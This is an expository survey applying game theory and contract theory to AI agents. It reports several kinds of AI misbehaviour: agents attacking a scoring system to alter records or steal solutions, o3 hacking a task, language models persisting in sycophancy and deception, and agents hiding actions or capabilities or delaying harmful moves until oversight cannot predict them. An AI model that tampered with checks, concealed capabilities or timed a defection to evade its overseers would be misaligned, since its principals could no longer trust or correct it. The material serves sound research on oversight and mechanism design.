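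Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kinds of agent would spread if those with above-average payoffs became more common. Making the code visible did not reliably favour cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both other kinds.

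The calculation compares only three kinds of agent, and a fourth might displace all three. A program equilibrium has to hold against every other program a player could submit. The experiments also involved only two players at a time, each able to see all of the other's code, and the models may have already learned good strategies for the prisoner's dilemma from their training data.

### A population deciding whether to attack

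Graber uses a mean field model of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to look for rules under which no agent would want to attack. The model starts with agents that have joined the message board and have correct answers to their tasks. An agent scores 1 if the scoring program accepts its answer and 0 if not. The agent believes with probability π that the program checks how it got the answer and will reject that answer. Its only choice is when to start attacking, if ever. Once it starts it can't stop, and its run ends at a fixed time.

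An attacker may find a way to alter the record of how it got its answer, at a rate ψ. The attackers may also find a method that works for everyone. The value an agent puts on this is ε*aM*, where *M* is the number of agents on the board as a share of all that ever join, *a* is how quickly attackers find such a method, and ε is how much the agent cares about the others. But an attacker also expects someone to catch it and shut it down at a rate η, which would give it a score of 0. At any moment, attacking is worthwhile if

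$$\pi(\psi + \varepsilon a M) > (1-\pi)\,\eta.$$

Altering the record helps only if the program checks it, which accounts for the π on the left. Being shut down matters only if the answer would otherwise have passed, which accounts for the 1 − π on the right. If M̄ is the largest value of *M*, no agent attacks when π is at or below

$$\pi^{**} = \frac{\eta}{\eta + \psi + \varepsilon a \bar M}.$$

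With ψ = 1, η = 0.5 and ε*a*M̄ = 0.47, the threshold is about 25%. Between 25% and 33%, some agents may attack while others do not, and above 33% every agent attacks at some point. These values illustrate the formula and are not estimates for the real agents.

The formula suggests three ways to prevent an attack. The evaluators could announce that nobody checks how agents get their answers, but then the test couldn't detect cheating. They could store the records where no agent can alter them, which makes ψ and *a* zero. Or they could raise η, perhaps by planting decoy passwords that trigger an alarm. In the example, agents that put π at 40% won't attack if η is at least 0.98. Without these protections, a believable check can make things worse by giving agents more reason to tamper with the evidence.

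#### What the model predicts

Graber compared the model with the published timeline of the agents on the board. The first version assumed all the agents held the same belief. A later version gave them different beliefs and used the recorded times of six technical discoveries.

| | Record | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that ever attacked | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| Share attacking during a steady early period | 22% | No such period | 21% |
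| When half the agents present were attacking | – | Correct hour | 2 hours late |
| Most agents to start attacking in one hour | 100 | 309 | 117 |
| Share attacking near the end | 92% | 71% | 83% |

The first version fitted the growth in participation less well than an S-shaped curve with three parameters. The later version fitted it much better than the curve, but its inputs included the discovery times, and Graber chose its other settings after searching about 3,000 combinations. When Graber instead let the attackers make a discovery within the model, it typically came 11 hours after the surge it was supposed to cause. A few coordinating agents made the real discoveries, whereas all agents in the model are interchangeable.

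The later version is also barely a game, because its agents respond to the same public discoveries but don't affect one another. Graber acknowledges this but argues that solving the game was still necessary to find the thresholds and to show that the interactions could be left out.

More data could refute the account. The later version implies that about a fifth of the agents were nearly certain of a check, between a tenth and a fifth did not believe in one, and the rest fell in between. Someone with the transcripts could test whether what the agents wrote is consistent with this. A second test would compare agents that joined the board at the same hour and had the same time left. If those with orders from a coordinator attacked earlier or more often, then the agents that responded to the discoveries weren't interchangeable either.

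#### Adding an action to the model

An unlisted action affects the three preventive measures differently. If π is zero, an agent that doesn't attack already expects the maximum score of 1. No new action can raise that score, so the guarantee holds whatever actions are added, as long as the agents care only about scores. An agent that wants something else, such as more computing time, might still attack.

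Protecting the records is less robust, because in the model the only benefit of attacking comes from altering them. Suppose an attacker could instead steal a legitimate solution and get the scoring program to accept it, at a rate of 1. With η = 0.5 and π = 40%, the benefit is 0.4 and the risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent attacks even though nobody can alter the records. This scenario is plausible, since according to the METR review that Graber uses, 89 of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour were looking for a solution to their task or for transcripts in a private dataset.

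Raising η works only until the agents get better at attacking. If a discovery doubles ψ from 1 to 2, the required η rises from 0.98 to about 1.65. Graber proves that a sequence of discoveries is harmless if π stays below the threshold for the highest ψ the agents can reach, but a designer would have to know that limit. In the versions where only attackers make discoveries, the prospect of a discovery can't start an attack, but it can sustain one at levels of π too low to have started it, so safeguards need to be in place before an attack begins.

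### Reasoning agents in repeated games

Equilibrium arguments also need a reason to think the players will reach an equilibrium. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, offers one for separately developed AI agents that play the same game repeatedly. The agents need no special training to reach the equilibrium.

Each agent starts with a finite set of strategies that its opponents might be using and gives each one a probability. After every round, it updates the probabilities from what it has seen. It then picks one strategy at random according to those probabilities and plays a best response to it. This is meant to resemble a language model, which samples its answers instead of always calculating the best one.

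The expected loss from sampling shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. If the strategies have probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss compared with the best plan is at most 1 − Σp<sub>k</sub>². For two strategies, this bound is 0.18 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and about 0.02 when they are 99% and 1%.

Kang proves that, for any margin of error, play eventually comes within that margin of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game and stays there. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. It assumes that each agent's menu includes the strategy its opponents are actually using, and that experience eventually rules out any alternative that would change the agent's best response. It also excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors.

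Kang reports that simulations of five repeated games, played by copies of a small language model, Qwen 3.5-27B, agreed with the theory. The model chose its opponent's likely strategy from a menu it was given, so the simulations don't show that it could have come up with the right menu by itself.

An equilibrium can also be unsafe. Kang counts it as a failure if agents don't approach one, but defecting in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and sellers can keep prices high in equilibrium by punishing each other's price cuts. The theorem predicts stability, but not which equilibrium the agents will reach.

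An added action can break an equilibrium that the agents have already reached. Suppose two sellers each earn 3 per round at a high price, and a seller who undercuts earns 5 once before the other retaliates. If the sellers care enough about later rounds, neither undercuts. But if one seller can also offer secret discounts that earn 5 every round, the high price is no longer an equilibrium, because that seller earns more by discounting. Kang assumes that everyone sees every action, which rules out secret discounts in the model.

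Each agent considers only strategies made of listed actions, so it gives any new action a probability of zero. If it sees an opponent use one, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero, and the theorem no longer applies. An agent could avoid this by reserving 1% probability for "something else", but it still couldn't work out a best response, because it would have no payoffs for that possibility and no prediction of what its opponent would do next.

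## Models of players who do not know which moves exist

The agents in Kang's theorem can't make sense of a new action because they never gave it a probability. Game theorists call this *unawareness*, which means not having a possibility in mind at all. It differs from thinking a possibility unlikely, because evidence can raise a low probability.

### Why a small probability is different

Suppose the guard thinks the thief uses the front door with probability 50%, the back door with 49% and the window with 1%. One morning some stock is missing, although both doors stayed bolted all night. This rules out the doors, so the window's probability rises to 100%. A second guard has considered only the doors and gives each 50%. The same evidence rules out everything this guard believed possible. Updating the old probabilities can't introduce the window, so the second guard has to think of it as a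 new possibility.

Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, distinguishes learning, in which a player discards possibilities, from discovery, in which she adds possibilities she had not conceived of. Ordinary games with private information allow only learning, because the players know different things but all have the same possible actions and events in mind. Unawareness also differs from what economists call ambiguity, in which a person has a possibility in mind but can't assign it a probability.

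A player who is unaware of an action is also unaware that she is unaware of it, so she sees no reason to allow for it in her plans.

### Schipper's delegation example

A game with unawareness contains several game trees, which are diagrams of the possible sequences of moves and their payoffs. The largest tree shows every physically possible move, and the smaller ones leave some out. Whenever a player moves, the model specifies which tree she has in mind. She chooses among the actions in that tree, but what happens next depends on the largest one. Another player may have a larger tree in mind and know that hers is smaller.

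In Schipper's first example, player 1 can do a job herself or delegate it to player 2, who has three possible actions, but player 1 knows of only two. Let player 1 be a shop owner and player 2 a contractor who could do her accounts. The 0 and the 10 in the last row are Schipper's, and the other numbers are for illustration.

| What happens | Owner gets | Contractor gets | In the owner's tree at first? |
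|---|---|---|---|
| Owner does the accounts | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Contractor works carefully | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| Contractor works hastily | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Contractor sells her customer list | 0 | 10 | No |

As the owner sees it, delegating earns her at least 6, so she delegates. She expects the contractor to work carefully, because that pays him more than working hastily. But his tree also includes selling the list, which pays him 10, so he sells it and she gets nothing.

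Each player has made the best choice in the game as they saw it, and all the solution concepts that economists had proposed for such games predict this play. Schipper argues that this play still shouldn't be called an equilibrium, because the players can't settle into it. The owner has now seen the list being sold, so next time she expects delegation to earn her 0, does the accounts herself and gets 5. Nothing in the second round surprises her, and the game stays the same from then on.

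Knowing every move doesn't get the owner the 8 she first hoped for. Careful work would earn the two of them 14 in total, but she can't rely on careful work unless she can prevent the sale or make it unattractive.

### Where discovery ends

Schipper describes the whole sequence as a *discovery process*, in which each state is a game with unawareness. After each round, a player's tree grows to include whatever that player has just discovered. If Γ is the current game and *s* the strategies the players use, the probability of moving to a game Γ′ is

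$$\tau(\Gamma' \mid \Gamma, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Gamma' \text{ is } \Gamma \text{ updated with what } s \text{ reveals} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A game that leads only to itself is *self-confirming*, a term from Schipper's *Self-Confirming Games* (2017), an earlier version of the work. Players in the model never forget an action, so their awareness can only grow, and the process can't return to a game it has left. The largest tree is finite, so there are only finitely many games, and every discovery process eventually reaches a self-confirming one. For example, if two players are each unaware of five actions at the start, at most ten rounds can bring a discovery.

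The main theorem also requires players to choose *rationalizable* strategies, which they can justify while assuming, as far as the evidence allows, that the other players are rational too. For every finite game with unawareness, some process of this kind leads to a self-confirming game that has a self-confirming equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, nobody discovers anything during play, everyone responds well to what they believe, and what they see agrees with those beliefs. Their beliefs about moves that nobody makes can still be wrong, so this condition is weaker than Nash equilibrium.

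The theorem doesn't limit how long discovery takes, and a long period without new discoveries, like the one before box surfing, is poor evidence that discovery has ended. The theorem also requires a finite game tree, so the argument that discovery must stop doesn't apply to an open action set.

### Actions that stay undiscovered

In Schipper's second example, each player has an action that the other doesn't know about. If the contractor works carefully, the owner can offer him a second, larger job, which brings her total payoff to 9 and his to 12. He doesn't know this, so he compares 6 for careful work with 10 for selling the list, and sells it. She then stops delegating, so he never works carefully and never learns about the second job, which would have left both of them better off. The owner would like to tell him about it, but the game gives her no move that would let her. This outcome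 is self-confirming even though the two players still have different game trees in mind.

If the contractor had worked carefully the first time, against his own interest as he then saw it, the owner would have offered him the second job. From then on he would have preferred careful work, and she would never have discovered that he could sell her list. An observer would see a reliable contractor and no sign of the harmful action. But if the second job became less valuable and his total fell to 9, he would sell the list.

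An action can also matter when nobody takes it. Schipper considers two people who want to meet but prefer different places. Suppose each gets 3 if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other's and 0 if they miss each other, while the first person can instead stay at home and get 2 for certain. If the second person knows she could have stayed at home and sees her go out, he can infer that she is heading for her favourite, since only meeting there would give her more than 2. If he doesn't know about that option, he can't infer where she is heading. When they play twice, she stays at home the first time to make him aware of the option, and the second time she gets her favourite. A designer whose model omitted staying at home would misinterpret her going out.

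### Suspecting that something is missing

Some players suspect that they have overlooked something. Schipper represents this suspicion with a placeholder action called "something" that has its own estimated payoff. In one example, a player can stop and earn 4, or continue with a cautious move that seems to be worth 3 but could reveal an unknown action of his partner's. He stops and never discovers the action if he is fully unaware of it, but continues and discovers it if he suspects that "something" exists and values it at more than 4.

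Schipper offers no theory of how a player should value an action she can't describe, so the estimate has to come from outside the model. A safety engineer who adds "the system does something we haven't thought of" to her model has the same problem, because nothing in the model determines the right payoff for it. If she sets the payoff at −10, she might add a safeguard, and if she sets it at −1,000,000, she might cancel the project.

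### What this means for a safety argument

A designer has to show that play won't reveal further actions before assuming that players will stay at a safe equilibrium. In the owner's first game, delegation followed by careful work was an equilibrium, but it didn't last a single round.

The owner recovers by solving the new game, much as Libratus did after an unlisted bet. But by then she has lost the 5 she could have earned by doing the accounts herself. If the first surprise had closed the shop, she would have had no second round in which to use what she learned.

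Schipper also assumes that players care only about the current round, which rules out the more worrying case of a player who delays an unexpected move. Suppose the contractor expects ten rounds and cares about all of them equally. If he sells the list in the first round, he earns 10 and the owner stops hiring him. If he works carefully for nine rounds and sells it in the tenth, he earns 9 × 6 + 10 = 64. The owner could not predict the sale from the first nine rounds, because they would all fit her model.

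### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

The owner might try to prevent surprises with a contract that sets the contractor's pay for every action in every circumstance. Economists call this a complete contingent contract, and in practice nobody can write one for a complicated job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the reward function of an AI system has gaps for many of the same reasons. The designers may not have thought of a case, may have decided that covering it would cost too much, or may have wanted something that no known method can train. They may also have left the gap deliberately, planning to revise the reward once they had seen how the system behaved. But a system that expects a new reward function may withhold information to keep the old one.

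People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill many of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from earlier AI safety work in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and is later used in a room with a vase in its path. Its reward function doesn't include vases, so it knocks the vase over. A person whose contract didn't mention vases would walk around the vase, because she would expect to be charged for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

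These implied terms can protect a principal from an action she has never thought of. Suppose the contractor expects a court to fine him 7 for selling the customer list. The sale is then worth only 3 to him, less than the 6 he gets from working carefully, so he works carefully and the owner gets her 8.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need outside support of this kind. They want AI systems to predict how a community would judge an action and to count predicted disapproval as a loss. They don't propose building in a fixed set of norms, because the right choice depends on the context. For example, the boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, or the vase might be sacred.

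This is a research agenda, and the paper doesn't test it. The predictions would have to be accurate even for actions that no community has judged before, and strong enough to change what the system does. METR's tests of o3 suggest that accurate predictions may not be enough, because the model hacked a task in a way it later acknowledged the user didn't want.

### When the agent's model is wrong

So far the principal has had the poor model. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the AI agent's model is wrong, and claims that this can make misaligned behaviour stable. Its first case is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are mistaken. The agent can agree or give an honest correction. Users approve of agreement with probability p<sub>S</sub> and of honest correction with probability p<sub>H</sub>.

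The agent can't represent these as two separate numbers. It assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, honesty wins it with probability 1 − θ. If it agrees in a share π of its answers, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

$$\theta^* = \pi\, p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H).$$

Suppose users approve of agreement 70% of the time and of honesty 90% of the time. An agent that knew both figures would be honest. But an agent that always agrees estimates θ at 0.7, concludes that honesty would win approval only 30% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest estimates θ at 0.1 and stays honest. Both habits are stable, and the dividing line between them is at π = ⅔.

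If agreement wins approval 30% of the time (p<sub>S</sub>) and honesty 40% (p<sub>H</sub>), neither habit lasts. An agent that always agrees concludes that honesty would win approval 70% of the time and switches. Once honest, it concludes that agreement would win approval 60% of the time and switches back. In this model, honesty is the only lasting behaviour when p<sub>H</sub> is above one half and p<sub>S</sub> is below it. An agent with correct beliefs would settle on honesty whenever p<sub>H</sub> is greater than p<sub>S</sub>.

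In the second case, which concerns deception, the experiment gives an agent 10 for honesty and 100 for successful deception, and an agent caught deceiving loses 100. Deception is therefore worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below (100 − 10)/(100 + 100) = 45%. Suppose the agent cannot believe that this chance exceeds 10%. If the true figure is 80%, deception loses 60 on average. The agent sees the failures, but the closest belief it can hold is 10%, which implies an average gain of 80, so it keeps deceiving. An agent that can't believe the chance is below 90% never deceives, whatever the true figure.

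If the agent's possible beliefs lie on both sides of 45%, honesty can last because the agent never tests deception, but the optimistic belief that would justify deceiving can also last. An agent that never tests deception resembles Schipper's contractor, who never works carefully and so never finds out about the second job. But Xu and colleagues' agent knows both of its actions and is wrong only about their results.

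The theory was tested on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each model made 50 successive choices and saw the results of its last 10. In the sycophancy test, the models were most consistently honest where the theory predicts honesty. When both approval rates were high, different runs settled on different behaviour, and when both were low, the models switched often. However, a model that repeated whatever had just won approval and switched otherwise would show a similar pattern. With approval rates of 20%, it would switch after 80% of its answers.

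The deception results are more striking but harder to interpret. The overconfident models deceived almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught, and the pessimistic ones almost never did. But the researchers had set the overconfidence and pessimism through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before it starts. The test shows that models act on a belief they are given despite evidence against it, but not that ordinary training produces such beliefs.

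Xu and colleagues recommend shaping what an agent can believe as well as what it is rewarded for. They call a system safe if no unsafe action can persist in the long run. To find the actions that can persist, they start with the complete set of actions and eliminate those the agent couldn't justify. A designer who starts with an incomplete set could therefore declare an unsafe system safe. Making the agent pessimistic about one kind of deception also wouldn't affect its beliefs about an action it discovers later.

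### Whether such models are useful

Some economists doubt that models of unawareness teach us much about principals and agents, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. The owner's first surprise is an example. Once we assume that she has overlooked the sale and that the contractor prefers it, we can read her loss from the table. The actual disagreement is about whether the designers of an AI system will overlook a catastrophic action, and the modeller has to answer that before the analysis begins.

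The economist Robin Hanson thinks this dismisses economics too quickly. He argues that employers, clients and voters have always delegated to people who could do things they hadn't thought of, so unawareness is common in real agency relations. If standard models had failed badly because they left it out, economists would have had strong reason to add it. Hanson concludes that we can already learn something about AI from agency theory, and that anyone who expects AI to be radically different has to argue for that. He also points out that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow fairly directly from its assumptions.

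The objection to simple models seems right about the owner's first surprise, but less so about Schipper's second example. In that example, the same starting position can lead to two different endings, and in one of them good behaviour hides a harmful action. This would be hard to see from the assumptions alone. Hanson's argument is strongest for AI systems about as capable as the people they work for. It is weaker for much more capable systems, because few agency models have a principal who understands less than her agent, and because a large gap in ability could make unawareness far more harmful than it is among people.

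Researchers could help to settle this with an experiment. They could ask principals to list everything an agent might do on a task, then have them delegate it to human contractors and to AI agents of increasing capability. The researchers would record the principals' losses from listed actions separately from their losses from missed ones. If the losses from missed actions were about the same for AI agents as for human contractors, and didn't grow with capability, that would support Hanson. If they grew quickly with capability while the losses from listed actions stayed flat, existing agency theory would be a poor guide. It would show that models of unawareness are useful if they could also predict something the modeller hadn't put in, such as which actions would stay undiscovered and what change in payoffs would lead to their discovery.

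## Contracts that hold when the agent's actions are unknown

Schipper's shop owner lost money because it had never occurred to her that a contractor might sell her customer list. A more cautious owner knows that she can't list everything a contractor could do, so she looks for a contract that works anyway. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) proves that her best guarantee, among contracts that don't involve chance, comes from a linear contract, which pays the contractor a fixed share of what he produces.

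### The bound for a share of output

In Carroll's model, a principal delegates a task to an agent and sees the output but not the action behind it. Each action has a cost to the agent and determines the probability of each level of output. The principal knows some of the actions available to the agent. Any other action might also be available, and she has no idea how likely that is. Neither output nor pay can fall below zero.

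The agent knows all of his actions and chooses the one that maximizes his average pay minus its cost. The principal gets the output minus what she pays him. She judges each contract by the lowest average payoff it could give her across all action sets that include the actions she knows about. The agent may have any abilities, but he uses them only to increase his own earnings, so he isn't an opponent like the thief in the shop.

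Suppose she knows of one job, with an average output of 100 and a cost to the agent of 16, and knows that he can also do nothing. If those were his only actions, a 16% share would be enough. He would receive 16, which just covers his cost, and she would keep 84. (Carroll assumes that an agent with two equally good options picks the one the principal prefers.)

But at 16% the job earns him nothing after costs, so almost any other action will tempt him. If he also has an effortless action that produces 1, he earns 0.16 from it and she gets 0.84. The effortless action could produce even less, so this contract guarantees her nothing.

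With a 40% share, the agent is paid 40 for the job, which costs him 16, so he nets 24. He will switch to an unknown action only if it nets him at least that much, so his average pay is at least 24 whatever he does. The principal keeps 60 for every 40 she pays him, so she is guaranteed an average of at least 1.5 × 24 = 36.

The general argument has the same two steps. Let *a* be the share and U<sub>0</sub> the most the agent can earn, after costs, from the actions the principal knows. Extra actions can't make him worse off, because he is free to ignore them, so

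$$\text{average pay} \;\ge\; \text{average pay} - \text{cost} \;\ge\; U_0.$$

The principal's payoff is always (1 − *a*)/*a* times the pay, and therefore

$$\text{principal's average payoff} \;\ge\; \frac{1-a}{a}\,U_0.$$

If the known job produces *y* on average and costs *c*, the bound equals (1 − *a*)(*y* − *c*/*a*). It is highest when *a* = √(*c*/*y*), where it equals (√*y* − √*c*)². In the example, that gives a share of 40% and a guarantee of (10 − 4)² = 36. She can't count on more, because the agent might have an effortless action that produces just over 60, which would leave her with just over 36.

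| Agent's share | Principal's payoff if she knows every action | Her guarantee if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 84 | 0 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 |
| 30% | 70 | 33 |
| 40% | 60 | 36 |
| 50% | 50 | 34 |
| 70% | 30 | 23 |

The higher share works like insurance. If no unknown actions exist, she pays 24 more than she needed to.

A principal who knows several jobs the agent could do should build the contract around the one with the highest guarantee, which may not be the one with the largest surplus. A second job that produces 64 at a cost of 1 creates a surplus of 63, less than the 84 from the first. But it gives her a higher guarantee, (8 − 1)² = 49, and the agent's share is only 12.5%.

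Carroll shows that the theorem's guarantee is the same whether the agent may have many unknown actions or at most one, as long as that one could be anything.

### Why other fixed contracts do no better

Suppose the known job produces either 200 or nothing, with equal probability, and the principal pays a flat bonus of 80 for any output above zero. The job still earns the agent 40 on average, or 24 after costs. But if the agent can also take an effortless action with slightly more than a 30% chance of producing 100, he earns more than 24 by taking it, and the principal gets only about 0.3 × (100 − 80) = 6.

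Carroll's proof turns any such contract into a linear one that is at least as good. On a plot of pay against output, the linear contract is a straight line that passes through the worst-case outcomes and lies on or above the original contract everywhere else. In the example, the worst-case outcomes are 0 and 100, so the line pays 80% of output, or 80 for an output of 100 and 160 for an output of 200.

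Under the bonus scheme, the principal always kept at least a quarter as much as she paid the agent, and her guarantee of 6 was a quarter of the 24 he earned from the known job. Under the new contract, she keeps exactly a quarter as much as she pays. But the agent now receives at least as much for every output, so the known job earns him more, 80 − 16 = 64, and her guarantee rises to 16. If the line had included a payment for zero output, she could have dropped that lump sum without affecting his choice.

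For every contract, there is a linear contract that matches or beats it, so the best linear contract is optimal. In the example, this is the 40% share. Other contracts can also be optimal, such as one that pays 80 for an output of 200 and nothing otherwise, which also guarantees 36. Carroll proves that only linear contracts are optimal if every known action, apart from doing nothing, could produce any of the possible outputs.

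A linear contract remains optimal in two more realistic versions of the model. In one, the principal knows that high output always costs the agent something. In the other, she has to promise him a minimum average payoff. Offering him a menu of contracts doesn't improve her guarantee.

A principal who knows every action can often do better with a more complicated contract than a linear one. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example with three actions and outputs of 0, 1 or 7. The best contract pays 3 for an output of 7 and nothing otherwise, which earns the principal 3.5 on average, while the best linear contract earns her 3. If unknown actions may exist, however, the bound above guarantees her only 0.67 under the first contract, while a linear contract with a share of about 58% guarantees 1.07.

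### Choosing the share at random

Carroll considered only contracts that the principal fixes in advance. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that the principal can usually do better by tossing a coin to choose between contracts. In the example, she could offer 40% on heads and 30% on tails. The agent sees the result before he acts.

On its own, a 30% share guarantees only 33, because the worst unknown action for that contract takes no effort and produces about 47. The worst action for a 40% share produces about 60. But an agent who can produce 60 without effort will do so at either share, since it pays him more than producing 47. The worst case for the coin toss is therefore an output of about 60 whichever way the coin lands. She keeps 60% of it on heads and 70% on tails, for an average of 39.

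Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, work out the best lottery. Any random choice among contracts can be improved, or at least matched, by making each of those contracts linear, so the agent still only ever sees a fixed share. The highest guarantee is

$$\max_{a}\; \frac{U_0(a)}{-\ln(1-a)},$$

where U<sub>0</sub>(*a*) is what the agent can earn from the known actions with a share of *a*. In the example this is about 49, compared with 36 for the best fixed share. The principal draws a share between 0 and about 51%, with shares near the top roughly twice as likely as those near zero. The advantage grows as the job becomes less profitable. If the job cost the agent 81 instead of 16, the best fixed share would guarantee 1 and the best lottery about 4.7.

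The lottery helps only if the agent's abilities don't depend on the result of the draw. Kambhampati notes that if the worst case can adapt to the contract the principal draws, no lottery beats the best fixed share. An agent that finished training before the draw has the same abilities whichever share is drawn. But an agent that trains after the draw may discover whatever pays best at that share, so the guarantee falls back to 36.

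### Learning from the agent's choices

A principal who hires repeatedly can discover some of the unknown actions. Suppose she offers a 40% share of output and learns that the first worker can produce output worth 70 without effort. If the next worker can do the same, the principal can cut the share almost to zero and still guarantee herself nearly 70.

*Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu, 2022) analyses a principal who hires a series of agents and observes the action each one takes. If the agents' action sets are unrelated, she learns nothing useful and should offer Carroll's contract every time. If later agents can do everything earlier ones could, and perhaps more, a linear contract is optimal in every period, whatever has happened so far.

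If all the agents have the same actions, the principal also learns from what the first agent didn't do. For example, if he produced 70, none of them can have an effortless way to produce 80, because he would have earned more by using it. Linear contracts remain optimal if she has used them from the start. After a non-linear contract, though, it may be best for her to repeat or modify that contract.

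The chance to learn also changes the first contract. With two periods and one known action, Liu finds that the principal should start with a higher share than Carroll's if action sets can grow, because a higher share makes it harder for productive actions to stay hidden. If the action set never changes, she should start with a lower share than Carroll's, since she may want to reuse the contract.

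The assumption that action sets can grow but not shrink seems more natural for an AI system, because developers keep adding tools and training. But in Liu's model each agent works once and has no reason to hide anything, while an agent that expects to be hired again might have a reason.

### An agent that hides what it can do

*Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) studies an agent who chooses which actions to disclose to the principal. The principal, who is less cautious than Carroll's, doesn't know that any actions are missing and designs the most profitable contract for the disclosed ones. The agent then behaves exactly as an honest agent with only those actions would, so she never discovers the hidden actions.

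Suppose the principal can verify the output but not the agent's costs. In the worked example, the agent's real cost is 16, but he can claim that it is 99. She then pays him 99 and keeps 1. If he claims 100, she makes no profit, but Deng and Li assume that she hires him anyway when she is indifferent, so he takes the entire surplus of 84.

If she can verify costs, he has to incur any cost he discloses, but he can still profit from wasting effort. Suppose the job either succeeds and produces 100 or fails and produces nothing. He shows her two ways of working:

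- An easy way, which succeeds half the time and costs him 8.
- A laborious way, which always succeeds and costs him 37, of which 21 is pure waste.

A 16% share gets the agent to work the easy way and leaves the principal 50 − 8 = 42. To make him prefer the laborious way, she has to offer 58%, which also leaves her 42. If she offers 58%, he receives 58 and makes a profit of 21. He would have made nothing if she had known his real options. Deng and Li prove that an agent who chooses the best set of actions to disclose can always secure at least 1/*e* (about 37%) of the surplus. The principal's profit can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the surplus.

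Carroll's principal is less exposed to this, but she still relies on what she believes about the agent. If he convinces her that the job costs him 81, she will offer him a 90% share and keep only 10 when he does it. Her guarantee still holds if the job costs him less than she believes. It fails if he has exaggerated his abilities and can't do the job at all.

### Actions like sabotage

Carroll's theorem assumes that output never falls below zero. UK AISI points out that this assumption excludes actions that could severely harm the principal, such as corporate sabotage, and that nobody should rule them out for an AI agent.

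Suppose an AI agent receives 40% of any positive output and nothing otherwise. It can do the known job, which always produces 100 and costs the agent 16 in effort. It also finds a gamble that takes no effort and produces 100 with probability 0.7 but loses 1,000 with probability 0.3.

| | Agent's average payoff | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Known job | 40 − 16 = 24 | 60 |
| Gamble | 0.7 × 40 = 28 | 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −258 |

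The agent prefers the gamble because its pay no longer depends on output once output falls below zero, not because it wants to hurt anyone. The first step of Carroll's proof still works, since the agent's average pay is at least 24, but the principal's payoff is no longer one and a half times that pay.

The size of the loss doesn't affect the agent's choice. With a 40% share, the agent will take any effortless gamble of this type that has less than a 40% chance of going wrong. A higher share deters some of these gambles. At 54%, the job earns the agent 38 and this gamble earns it 37.8, so the agent does the job and the principal gets 46. But even a 100% share can't deter a gamble that goes wrong less than 16% of the time, because the agent saves more by avoiding the cost of the job than it expects to lose in pay.

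Carroll's model can handle losses with a known limit. If the worst possible output is −L, the principal pays a share of output plus L, so the agent receives something for producing nothing and loses it by causing harm. With L = 100, the best share is about 28%. The agent receives 57 for an output of 100, 28 for an output of zero and nothing for the worst loss. The guarantee falls as L grows:

| Largest possible loss | Principal's best guarantee with a fixed contract |
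|---|---|
| 0 | 36 |
| 10 | 32 |
| 50 | 18 |
| 100 | 3 |
| More than about 110 | 0 |

In the last row she does best by paying nothing. With a possible loss of 1,000, for example, the agent needs a share of at least 16% to prefer the job to doing nothing, so she would have to pay it 176 for an output of 100. Even the guarantee of 0 relies on Carroll's assumption about ties, that an agent that earns nothing either way will do nothing rather than cause harm.

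UK AISI asks which mechanism would be best if the principal could accept a less useful model in return for a lower probability of harm. The example contains a simple version of that choice. Let *p* be the probability that the agent has the gamble with a 30% chance of loss. A 40% share is worth 60 − 318*p* to the principal on average, and a 54% share is worth 46 whether or not the agent has the gamble. The 54% share is better if *p* is above about 4.4%.

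This calculation requires a probability and a description of the gamble, which Carroll's theorem was designed to do without, and it covers only one gamble. If a gamble is so unlikely to fail that no share would deter the agent from taking it, the principal has to limit the agent's actions in another way, for example by using a quantilizer, which doesn't always take the option with the highest reward.

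### Other motives and mistaken beliefs

The bound also depends on the agent caring only about pay and cost. An unknown action might instead bring the agent a private benefit, as selling the customer list did for the contractor. Carroll allows for this if the principal knows how large the benefit could be. The principal then treats the known job as if it cost the agent that much more. In the example, a possible private benefit of 9 raises the best share to 50% and lowers the guarantee to 25. If the benefit could be as large as 84, no contract guarantees the principal anything.

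Carroll therefore considers the model unsuitable when the agent might steal the entire output. It seems equally unsuitable for an AI system whose goals nobody can describe, because the designer cannot put an upper limit on what the system might gain from an action.

The guarantee also requires the agent to predict the results of its actions correctly. Suppose it wrongly believes that an effortless action will produce 70 on average when it really produces 10. With a 40% share, it expects to earn 28 and chooses that action over the known job. The principal gets 6, below her guarantee of 36.

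In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) design contracts for an agent with wrong beliefs about its environment. They compared contracts in 20 trials of a small simulated task with random rewards and costs. When the agent's beliefs were wrong, the principal promised more than when both parties had accurate beliefs, but paid out less. The agent overestimated its earnings, and the principal benefited.

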